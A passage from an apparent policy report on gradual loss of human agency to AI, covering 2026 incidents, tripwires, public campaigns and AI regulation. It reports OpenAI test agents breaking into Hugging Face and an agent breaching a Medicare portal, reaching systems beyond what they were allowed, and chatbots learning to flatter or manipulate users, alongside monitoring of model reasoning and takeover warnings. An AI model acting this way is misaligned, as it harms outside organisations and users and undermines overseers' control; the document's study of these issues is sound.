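| Agents get into the outside system | 18 June | 11 July |
| OpenAI identifies its agents' role | By 12 August | 20 July |
| OpenAI tells the organisation affected | 10 September | 20 July |
| The public learns of the breach | 24 September | 16 July, from Hugging Face |

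The Hugging Face case shows that people can notice something without recognising what it means. Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026) write in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* that OpenAI did not detect the activity until mid-July. By OpenAI's account, a team saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. They fixed the immediate faults, and the tests resumed. The software developer Simon Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI got in touch with Hugging Face when it announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI took four more days to realise that its own agents were responsible. It could have stopped the tests at any time but, like Wiener's factory owner, didn't know that it should.

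In the Medicare case, most of the delay had little to do with the speed of machines. OpenAI found the breach eight weeks after it happened, through a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It then took another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*, OpenAI's framework for reporting such cases puts those that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track". The email went to a public mailbox that officials checked once a day, and the news took nine more days to reach the prime minister's office. The government's own systems had missed the breach. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese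 said investigators would look into why.

Delays like these are easier to fix than a shortage of human brainpower. Software can also help people keep up with the speed of machines. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported that its AI-assisted monitoring had flagged the attack, and that it had used language models to reconstruct what happened from more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its staff more than a day before the breach, though it made this estimate after it knew what to look for. The system was not running on those tests, so the failure was at least partly one of coverage. Relying on one AI system to watch another extends premise 1 to oversight itself, which is a reason to have several independent monitors and people who can question them.

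Neither case shows an irreversible loss. The Medicare portal held aggregated statistics, and OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. The agents that broke into Hugging Face lost their access. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review. The report found early signs of relevant abilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. It called the likelihood, nature and timing of that risk "unusually ambiguous".

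The public hears only about incidents that somebody detected, so the known cases can't show how many went unnoticed. They also provide little direct evidence about feeds, advice or the replacement of staff. A gradual loss of skill or bargaining power may not leave records or a victim who complains, as a break-in does. Experts took weeks to understand an attack that filled their own logs, so societies could plausibly take years to recognise a slow loss of agency, although they would probably also have years before it became permanent.

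### Would people agree on a warning?

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in forms in a room, then let smoke in through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two people whom the experimenters had told to ignore it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used this result in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that people who see smoke already know there may be a fire, and that an alarm is useful mainly because everyone knows the others have heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He predicted that no event would do the same for AI before it was too late.

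Experts can't be relied on to warn of the danger either, because they may be wrong until the last moment. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933. Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

The events of 2026 partly bear Yudkowsky out. OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot", and Torreggiani and colleagues quote the UN panel as calling it among "the clearest real-world warnings yet" that people could lose control of AI. Nobody disputed that the breach had happened, but other observers pointed out that people had switched off some of the safeguards for the tests, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei and President Trump disagreed about whether AI needed new limits.

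But the students in the experiment stayed in their seats because nobody spoke up, whereas in 2026 many people did, including the heads of the companies involved. The obstacle was open disagreement, which evidence and politics can settle without unanimity. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and governments signed a treaty to limit the chemicals responsible in 1987, while scientists were still working out the details. It helped that few companies made the chemicals and that substitutes were in sight. A slow loss of agency has no equivalent of a hole that a satellite can photograph, so Yudkowsky's argument may apply to it even better than to the sudden event he had in mind.

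### Tripwires

One way to settle the disagreement beforehand is a tripwire, a measurable condition that people agree on together with the action they will take when it occurs. After the July breach, OpenAI introduced a rule that staff should pause an activity that sets off one of its most severe security alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Someone who was unsure might reasonably have let a test continue before, but under the rule uncertainty is a reason to stop. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person.

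Hendrycks and colleagues describe an older threshold. Before the first atomic test, scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In this account, Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk would be acceptable, and Compton chose three in a million. Calculations put the danger below that figure, and the test went ahead. The threshold was usable because physicists could calculate the risk, but nobody can calculate the probability that people will lose their influence over the economy.

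The same paper doubts that tripwires would work between rival states. Under one proposal, the great powers would all pause once tests found hazardous abilities, such as hacking. But armed forces want those abilities, and without a way to check on one another, each country would suspect the others of continuing in secret. This objection is much weaker inside a single country, where a regulator can inspect the companies and hospitals that a rule covers.

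The most useful tripwires for the slow loss of agency would probably measure whether people can still do without a system, rather than how much they use it. For example, a hospital could work for one day a year without its scheduling software. If the wards couldn't cope, it would have to train more staff before it automated anything else. Banks and airlines already rehearse for computer failures. The main weakness of the idea is that managers might prepare only for the rehearsal. They might also persuade the hospital's board to relax the standard in the year they failed it, so someone outside the hospital should set the standard and enforce it.

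### The cost of acting too early

In 1976 the American government feared that a new strain of swine flu would cause a deadly epidemic, and vaccinated about 45 million people within a few months. The epidemic never came. The vaccine caused Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, in roughly one in 100,000 of those who received it. The government stopped the programme, and public trust in vaccination suffered. Officials had acted on a real sign of danger, and given what they knew they may even have been right to act, but the false alarm still harmed people.

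Warnings about machines have often been wrong about timing. In 1964 a committee of prominent Americans told President Johnson that automation was breaking the link between jobs and income, yet unemployment fell for the rest of the decade. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because software would outdo them within five years or perhaps ten. Hospitals kept hiring them, and he later admitted he had been wrong about the timing. If medical schools had taken his advice, patients would now be waiting longer for their scans.

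People who make rules early also can't see what they will be regulating. In 1865 Britain's parliament, thinking of heavy steam engines, required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag. Parts of the law held back light motor cars until 1896. Rules can also protect large companies, which can afford lawyers to comply with them, and so leave people dependent on fewer suppliers.

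These are good reasons to distrust anyone who offers a date, but weaker reasons to dismiss the mechanism, because a forecast can be right about how something will happen even if it is wrong by decades about when. A warning that leads people to prevent the harm can also look like a false alarm afterwards. The Korea Times reports Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies put more time into safeguards. If nothing has happened by September 2027, critics will call it a false alarm and supporters will credit the safeguards, and it may be impossible to tell who is right. Advocates could protect their credibility by stating in advance what evidence would show they were wrong.

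Delayed action has harmed people too. Torreggiani and colleagues cite the historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz, who found that owners of steam engines argued that innovation was moving too fast for rules, and deadly boiler explosions stayed common into the early 1900s. They also cite social media, where juries returned verdicts against Meta and YouTube only in 2026, although internal documents indicate that companies had known of harm to young people. In both cases, late action could still reduce the number of future victims, though it did little for earlier ones.

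### When waiting makes sense

Waiting is rational when it is likely to bring better information before the harm becomes permanent. A calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on that likelihood. Suppose that preventing a particular loss of agency costs 10 units, the loss would do harm equivalent to 1,000 units, and there is a 5% chance that the danger is real. A government that acts now pays 10 whether or not the danger is real. A government that waits pays nothing if the danger isn't real. If the danger is real, it pays 10 if it recognises the danger in time, and otherwise suffers the loss of 1,000.

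| Invented example | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Act now | 10 |
| Wait, with a 90% chance of recognising a real danger in time | 5.45 |
| Wait, with a 50% chance of recognising a real danger in time | 25.25 |

The figure for the second row is 5% of (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000), and for the third it is 5% of (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1,000). Waiting is better if the chance of recognising the danger in time is above about 81%. The two sides could therefore agree on how likely and how bad the danger is, and still disagree about whether to act, because only one of them trusts society to notice it in time.

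The example also suggests a third option, which is to prepare while waiting. If spending 1 unit on monitoring, compulsory reporting and trained staff raised the chance of recognising the danger in time from 50% to 90%, the expected cost would be 6.45, which is less than acting now and far less than waiting unprepared. Preparation is useful even to someone who thinks the danger is probably imaginary, and it depends much less than early rules do on guessing what the harm will be.

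The calculation deserves no more confidence than its estimates of the loss and its probability, and nobody has a reliable figure for either. If the loss is large enough, even a tiny probability would justify almost any expense. The calculation also depends on early action working, but an early rule may fail to address the danger at all. Caution often protects people other than those who pay for it. A hospital that keeps spare staff pays for them this year, but the benefit may go to patients 20 years from now.

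The case for waiting therefore differs from one decision to another. A city can reasonably let its residents use route planners and see what happens, because they will notice bad directions within the hour and can still follow the road signs. It has much less reason to wait when its hospitals are about to lose the last staff who can run the wards without software to retirement, because by the time anyone knows whether that was a mistake, there may be nobody left to train their successors.

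## Organised public pressure

The nurse could protect some of her own agency by deleting the video app, following the road signs and asking a friend about the job at the other hospital. Supporters of premise 5 think that opting out one at a time won't stop the wider loss, and that people need to act together to put pressure on companies and governments.

### Why opting out isn't enough

Many products become more useful to each person as more people use them, which economists call a network effect. If a nurse's colleagues swap shifts in a group chat, she loses the swaps by leaving, while the chat carries on almost unchanged. Such a product can have many willing users who would prefer that it didn't exist. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, measured this among American students. On average, the students wanted $59 to give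 up TikTok for four weeks while others stayed on it, but would have paid $28 to have everyone, including themselves, give it up.

At work the nurse has even less choice, because she can't refuse the hospital's scheduling software and keep her job. The hospital may in turn be afraid of losing ground to its rivals, and AI companies have the same fear. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares them to players in a game where each side does best for itself by refusing to cooperate, although both would gain from cooperation. These invented figures show what one company gets from each combination of choices:

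| Invented example | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 8 | 3 |
| Company races | 10 | 5 |

Two companies get 8 each if both slow down and 5 each if both race, but each company gets 2 more by racing, whatever its rival does. Outside pressure can change the result if it makes a racing company lose more than 2 in customers, staff or fines, because the company then does better by slowing down, whatever its rival does.

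Sometimes companies will slow down once each knows that the other will too. Suppose the managers are so worried about the technology that racing alone is worth only 7 to them. They will then slow down if they trust the rival to do so, and race if they don't. Employees of Google and OpenAI relied on this reasoning when they signed a joint letter against government pressure to drop limits on military AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their argument that dividing the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

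Pressure can also put a subject on politicians' agenda and make it risky for them to do nothing. In 2025 Governor Greg Abbott wanted Texas to be the "epicenter of AI development". As voters turned against data centres, the huge buildings that house AI's computers, he announced that the state would stop issuing permits for them, Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

Campaigners depend on people inside the companies for facts that outsiders can't get. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave journalists and officials thousands of pages of the company's internal research. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked AI companies not to forbid criticism about risks. The Hill reported that six of them stayed anonymous. A campaign can offer such people lawyers and an audience, which makes speaking out easier.

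### From a pause to tools for pacing

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published the best-known early appeal in March 2023. It asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Harari and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk launched his own AI company that year.

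On 22 October 2025 the institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) counted more than 800 prominent signatories at the start, and Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported over 50,000 signatures. Requiring public support would give people a say over the technology. But the ban wouldn't affect the nurse's feed, which is far from superintelligent.

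The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 covered more of the warning about a gradual loss of human agency. It called for human control over AI, limits on concentrated power, protection for children and human relationships, legal liability for AI companies, and a ban on superintelligence. The signatories included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Their support makes it harder to dismiss the cause as partisan, though people who agree on a broad declaration may disagree on how to turn it into law.

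On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They explained that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone (text reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). A copy of the list from that day records 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei was among them (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). A day later there were more than 1,200 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

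The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the employees did not ask for a stop or a pause. They wanted a way to slow the research to be put in place, and left open when to use it. This was much less than campaigners had demanded in 2023, but this time the request came from people who would have to slow their own work.

*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, describes how such a tool might work. If tests found a sufficiently dangerous ability in one company's model, that company would pause some of its work and tell the others, which would pause too. They would resume once they had suitable precautions. The proposal cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought laboratories should pause on finding such an ability. Competition law could be an obstacle because it restricts agreements between rivals to hold back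 products, so companies have a practical reason to want a government's approval.

### What followed the July letter

On 4 September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the laboratories to work together to pace development, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). Four days later Jacob Coxon made his public accusations against Anthropic and OpenAI. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing three steps:

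1. AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them.
2. The companies coordinate the pace of development.
3. Countries cooperate on it.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he agreed about pacing and promised to match that commitment. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, though he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

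Evaluators inside a company could notice a danger earlier and tell people outside, which would help with the timing problem. But neither company promised to slow development, and a company can ask the evaluators it invited to leave.

These promises came after the July letter, but the letter may not have caused them. Amodei had signed it, so it may only have recorded what he already thought. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in by AI agents 12 days before the letter, and the shock could have led to both the letter and the promises. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, but it was dealing with the consequences of the break-in at the time. Showing that the letter mattered would require evidence from inside the companies, such as minutes of a meeting where managers changed a plan because of it.

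A smaller case offers better evidence of influence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation, and planned to give another $25 million. The fund then helped to defeat Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI safety law, in a congressional primary in June. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Brockman withdrew the second donation amid massive objections from OpenAI's employees. The objections had a clear target and changed where his money went, but not how OpenAI develops AI.

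### Protesters and parents

Street protests have been small. About two dozen people joined a "Stop the AI Race" rally outside a San Francisco software conference on 17 September (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). On 20 October activists held a walkout in 50 American cities and college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development until the public and Congress had set limits. About two dozen people gathered at OpenAI's office, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026). The organiser, a new group called Irreplaceable, wants ordinary people to have a say in where AI is used and a share in its benefits. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists National Nurses United, a trade union, as a partner.

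The protests had grown a little by November. Stop the AI Race held rallies in about 20 cities on 14 November, shortly before a meeting between President Trump and Xi Jinping, and asked the two leaders to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reported about 150 people in San Francisco and 100 in Paris. Hundreds marched for a pause in London that month, and more than 300 had marched in February, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

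Critics question how spontaneous this movement is. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that Irreplaceable offered organisers $2,000 a week, did not name its donors and shared a strategist with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit funded by effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its donors have long funded research on AI risks. Trade unions and political parties normally pay organisers too, so the salaries are weak evidence that the movement is not spontaneous. The complaint about unnamed donors is fairer, especially because the group itself objects to hidden influence.

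Parents have campaigned for longer, and their complaints are closer to premise 2. They object to features that hold children's attention, such as autoplaying videos and endless feeds. After 14-year-old Molly Russell took her own life in 2017, her father Ian spent years campaigning over the posts that platforms had shown her. In 2022 a British coroner found that such posts had contributed to her death. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her teenage son formed an intense attachment to one of its characters and killed himself. In 2025 the company stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s. It mentioned news reports and regulators' questions when explaining the decision, which is more direct evidence that pressure worked than the timing alone.

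American parents have also found a way out of the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues measured. Families who join Wait Until 8th, a campaign founded in Texas in 2017, pledge not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. A pledge takes effect only when at least ten families in the same grade have signed, so no child is the only one without a phone. The pledge requires no law or company's permission, but it works best where the families know one another.

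### Worry and votes

In a recent ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 62% of Americans, and most supporters of each party, saw a high risk that people would become unable to decide things for themselves without AI. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that fewer people, 33%, saw a high risk of human extinction. In the same poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but 49% called it bad for them personally. Some may believe that AI steers other people but not themselves, a pattern psychologists have also found in opinions about advertising and propaganda.

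In an Associated Press-NORC poll, 64% of respondents said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. However, that question mentioned no trade-offs, and people can call any number of aims important. About half said the same of promoting innovation, which could conflict with slowing AI down. Few thought that either party would handle AI better, which left many worried people with no obvious way to vote on the issue.

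*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a Rutgers survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, found that worry doesn't stop people from using AI. One of the researchers said that using AI seemed to raise people's confidence much faster than their knowledge.

In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits opposition to data centres with helping to shape key races in the congressional elections of 3 November, in which the Democrats won control of Congress. In an NBC exit poll that Nazzaro and Frazin cite, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote and another 33% called them a "major" factor, though the economy, prices, corruption and the state of democracy mattered more. Voters also approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit data centres, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the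 Midterms*.

These votes had consequences, but few of them seem to have been about human agency. That article reports an August survey in which 1,000 Americans were asked why they opposed data centres. Some 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. Opponents of data centres were also more likely to intend to vote Democratic, even after adjustment for party loyalty and ideology. That is consistent with the issue winning votes, but a single survey can't show that the issue changed anyone's mind.

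### Two campaigns that succeeded

Lovely (2026) looks for lessons in the 1980s movement to freeze nuclear arsenals in *Freeze AI!*. The earlier campaign against atmospheric nuclear tests may be more useful, because historians have good evidence of its effect.

In March 1954 an American test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. More than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against nuclear weapons. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations an appeal from more than 9,000 scientists. Volunteers in St. Louis collected children's milk teeth, in which the level of strontium-90, a radioactive substance from the tests, had risen sharply during the 1950s. In November 1961 tens of thousands of American women stopped work for a day to protest. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban tests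 in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave the protesters and Pauling the main credit for moving Kennedy towards the treaty. The historian Lawrence Wittner supports this view in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), using government records from several countries. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 also helped, because it had frightened both sides. Each country could detect the other's atmospheric tests from far away, so neither had to take the other's word. The treaty removed most of the fallout, but it allowed underground tests and the arms race continued. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

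Opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe succeeded by putting pressure on shops. The first large shipments of GM soya arrived in 1996, soon after the British government had admitted that people could catch a fatal brain disease from beef it had called safe. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned at ports and outside supermarkets. By the end of 1999, the big British chains had removed GM ingredients from their own-brand food or had promised to do so. European Union governments approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004.

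The sociologist Rachel Schurman's *Fighting "Frankenfoods"* (2004) attributes this success to the structure of the food industry. A few supermarket chains sold most of the food and depended on their reputations. They could switch to ordinary ingredients fairly cheaply, and their suppliers had to follow. Campaigners therefore only had to worry a handful of retailers rather than persuade every shopper.

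Both campaigns could show people a physical substance in their children's teeth or their food, and both found a small group able to remove it. Campaigns against data centres have similar advantages, since everyone can see the buildings and a council can refuse a permit. Campaigns to change social media feeds lack these advantages. In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook in protest at hate speech, but its revenue still grew because it had millions of smaller advertisers. Campaigners who want to change what a feed maximises would probably do better to target investors, app stores or schools than to ask users or advertisers to leave.

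### Can people organise through the systems they fear?

If feeds shape what people believe, their owners could weaken a campaign by hiding its posts or encouraging its supporters to quarrel. The record so far suggests they can't easily prevent one. In experiments, altering feeds changed opinions only slightly, and the backlash of 2026 grew while people were using these products. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Elon Musk, who owns X, spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, yet Democrats won nearly all the statewide races there. A national swing to the Democrats explains some of that, so the result sets only a rough limit on what money and a feed can do together.

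People can also organise offline. Common Dreams' *'Halt the Out-of-Control Tech Oligarchs'* describes 19 events on one day across Washington state to demand a pause in building data centres. Volunteers collected signatures outside a railway station and displayed signs on a motorway bridge. Campaigns like this could survive even if social media algorithms hid their posts, but they would find it harder if most people asked a few chatbots whether the cause was worth supporting, and the companies behind those chatbots decided what they could answer.

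### Company motives and company money

Sceptics also suspect companies of supporting the campaigns that suit them. Axios reports that Altman said OpenAI helped shape the wording of the July letter, and supporting a demand for tools that nobody is yet required to use commits a company to very little. Strict rules can also protect large firms from small ones. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists and bootleggers had both wanted the law to stop shops selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers because the ban removed legal competition for their illegal sales.

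A rule isn't bad just because some of its supporters profit from it. Bootleggers profited from Sunday closing laws, for example, but that had no bearing on whether the laws were right. Campaigners can still ask whether a proposal would bind the companies that endorse it, and whether an outsider could tell if they broke it. Amodei's proposed embedded evaluators would meet these conditions if they could publish their findings and the company couldn't dismiss them.

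The industry also openly spends money to oppose regulation. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the November elections and the primaries before them. Public First, a rival fund that supports stricter rules and receives money from Amodei, spent more than $63 million. NDTV Profit reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But many of the 41 had safe seats and would probably have won anyway. Sledge (2026) calculates in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of AI funds' direct spending went to contested general-election races, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

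Campaign spending can also draw attention to the other side's cause. The two funds spent a combined $21.3 million on the primary that Bores lost, and he told Sledge that the spending had helped raise the profile of AI as an issue. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, but he then backed state AI regulations that its donors opposed.

The industry is better placed to block laws than to win elections. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. Campaigners also need a majority in the House and a president who won't veto the bill, and their opponents can stop it at any of these stages. One good election is therefore rarely enough, and a campaign has to last for years.

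### Symbolic and harmful rules

Politicians under pressure may choose whatever looks most like action, even if it is only a gesture. After Abbott promised to stop issuing data centre permits in Texas, the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still granting some. That finding led the state to shut down the automatic system that had issued them. Seattle stopped new data centres in June, but an activist there told Common Dreams that developers might simply move to the surrounding county, and then to other parts of the state if the county acted too. Even a nationwide halt would not change what the nurse's feed maximises.

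A rule can also meet campaigners' demands and still cause harm. In 2002, during a severe food shortage, Zambia refused American maize because it might be genetically modified (GM). The government feared for people's health and for farm exports to Europe. European campaigners had helped to create both fears, though they had not set out to keep food from hungry Zambians. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the evidence and found no sign that GM foods on the market were riskier to eat than ordinary ones.

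These cases are a reason to choose demands carefully, but they don't show that doing nothing is safer. A campaign for human agency would have to ask for changes that affect the mechanisms its supporters fear, such as a feed that lets users change its target, or a hospital that keeps enough trained staff to run its wards without software. It could also ask for a review after a few years, comparing places with and without the rule to see whether it had helped. Campaigners often resist such reviews because opponents may use them to repeal everything, but without a review, a mistaken rule can stay in force as long as people still have the fear that led to it.

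## What governments can do and have done

Some changes that campaigners want are already law. Governments have banned a few practices, but more often they require companies to disclose information or let injured people sue. The table sorts the main measures by the part of the warning they address. "Timing" covers measures that help people recognise a danger sooner or that delay it.

| Mechanism | Measure | Legal force | Status in early December 2026 |
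|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b): bans harmful manipulation | Binding | In force since February 2025 |
| Manipulation | EU Digital Services Act: bans deceptive interfaces, requires a feed without profiling | Binding | Fully in force since February 2024 |
| Reliance | China's rules on human-like AI services | Binding | In force since 15 July 2026 |
| Reliance | New York's and California's laws on companion chatbots | Binding | In force since November 2025 and January 2026 |
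| Reliance | Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts | Binding | In force since December 2025 |
| Replacement | EU data protection law: limits fully automated decisions | Binding | In force since 2018 |
| Replacement | California's ban on firing by AI alone | Binding | Passed in September 2026 |
| Timing | California's SB 53: safety plans and incident reports | Binding | In force since January 2026 |
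| Timing | New York's RAISE Act: safety plans and incident reports | Binding | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Timing | Illinois's SB 315: adds independent audits | Binding | Passed in 2026 |
| Timing | Sobel bill (Britain) and Sanders-Casar bill (US): ban superintelligence | None unless passed | Introduced in September 2026 |
| Timing | White House accord with six AI companies | Voluntary | Signed on 29 September 2026 |
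| Timing | US-China dialogue on AI | Diplomatic | Announced on 25 September 2026 |

### What counts as illegal manipulation in the EU

The AI Act's two bans on manipulation took effect on 2 February 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator. Article 5(1)(a) forbids anyone to sell, supply or use an AI system if all of the following are true:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
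2. The aim or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially. The technique must appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, so that she takes one she would not otherwise have taken.
3. The decision causes significant harm to her, to another person or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

A subliminal technique, such as flashing an image too quickly to see, works without the person noticing. A deceptive one presents false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice. "Purposefully manipulative" sounds as if somebody has to intend the manipulation, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) treats the ban as limited in that way. The European Commission disagrees in its *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, writing that a system can break the rule without any human intending it to, for example by learning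 manipulative habits from its training data or by exploiting the feedback people give it, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the words "the aim or the effect" support the Commission's view.

An exception covers incidental manipulation if the company took suitable precautions. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o within days, so it could perhaps have relied on this exception.

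The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Act's preamble includes harm that builds up over time, which matters for chatbots, but *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) warns that such harm will be hard to prove. An investigator would have to show that months of conversations, rather than a divorce or an illness, made someone worse off.

Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. It still requires materially distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it doesn't require a particular technique or mention an informed decision. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalty is so severe, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly.

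### A flattering chatbot and an engaging feed

Suppose a chatbot praises the nurse's wish to stay, and she then turns down the job at the other hospital. Suppose also that the algorithm behind her morning feed has been trained to hold her attention when she is tired.

| Condition | Flattering chatbot | Engagement-driven feed |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden technique | Possibly, if training on ratings taught it to flatter | Possibly, if it exploits tiredness, though most users know it wants their attention |
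| Distorted decision | Only if she would have taken the job after an honest answer | Hard to show, because she makes hundreds of small decisions to keep watching |
| Significant harm | Unlikely for an ordinary job, likely if a chatbot encourages suicide | Possible for a child who sees posts about self-harm, unlikely for changed tastes |

Neither case would probably break the law. The bans should cover the worst conduct, such as a chatbot that talks a depressed teenager into hurting himself, but most of what premise 2 describes falls short of significant harm. The changed opinions in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, for example, are not an injury. The Act is also hard to enforce when users are content, like the Claude users who rated misleading conversations highly, because satisfied users don't complain to a regulator.

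Two more gaps affect chatbots in particular. *Beyond Accuracy* points out that an answer can mislead without being inaccurate, for instance by sounding far more certain than the evidence allows. Loneliness also does not obviously fit Article 5(1)(b), since the preamble's examples of a vulnerable situation are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority, yet many of the people who depended most on Claude had nobody else to turn to.

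Legislators had a reason to set the threshold so high, because a ban on every influence that exploits a weakness would cover much advertising and even a charity's photographs of hungry children. Officials would also have to decide which influences are improper.

### Choosing a feed without profiling

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or seriously impair their ability to decide freely, unless consumer or data protection law already covers the practice. The rule requires no proof of harm, so a "cancel" button hidden behind five screens could break it even if nobody lost more than a few euros. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its blue tick misled users about whose identity X had checked.

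Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. The nurse can therefore get a feed that ignores her past behaviour, but she has to ask for it because the law lets platforms keep the profiled feed as the default. Meta made the alternative hard to find and kept returning people to the profiled feed. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ruled against the company and ordered it to respect users' choice. The feed experiments suggest that this right would shorten people's visits more than it would change their opinions.

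The Commission went further in February 2026, when it provisionally concluded that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the DSA. It objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised feed. If courts uphold such a decision, a regulator could make a company change what its feed is built to do, rather than only offer users a choice of settings.

### Laws against dependence

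New York and California regulate companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. Both states require companies to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. New York's law requires the chatbot to remind people at least every three hours that it isn't human. California requires such reminders for users the company knows are minors, along with a suggestion to take a break. It also lets injured people sue.

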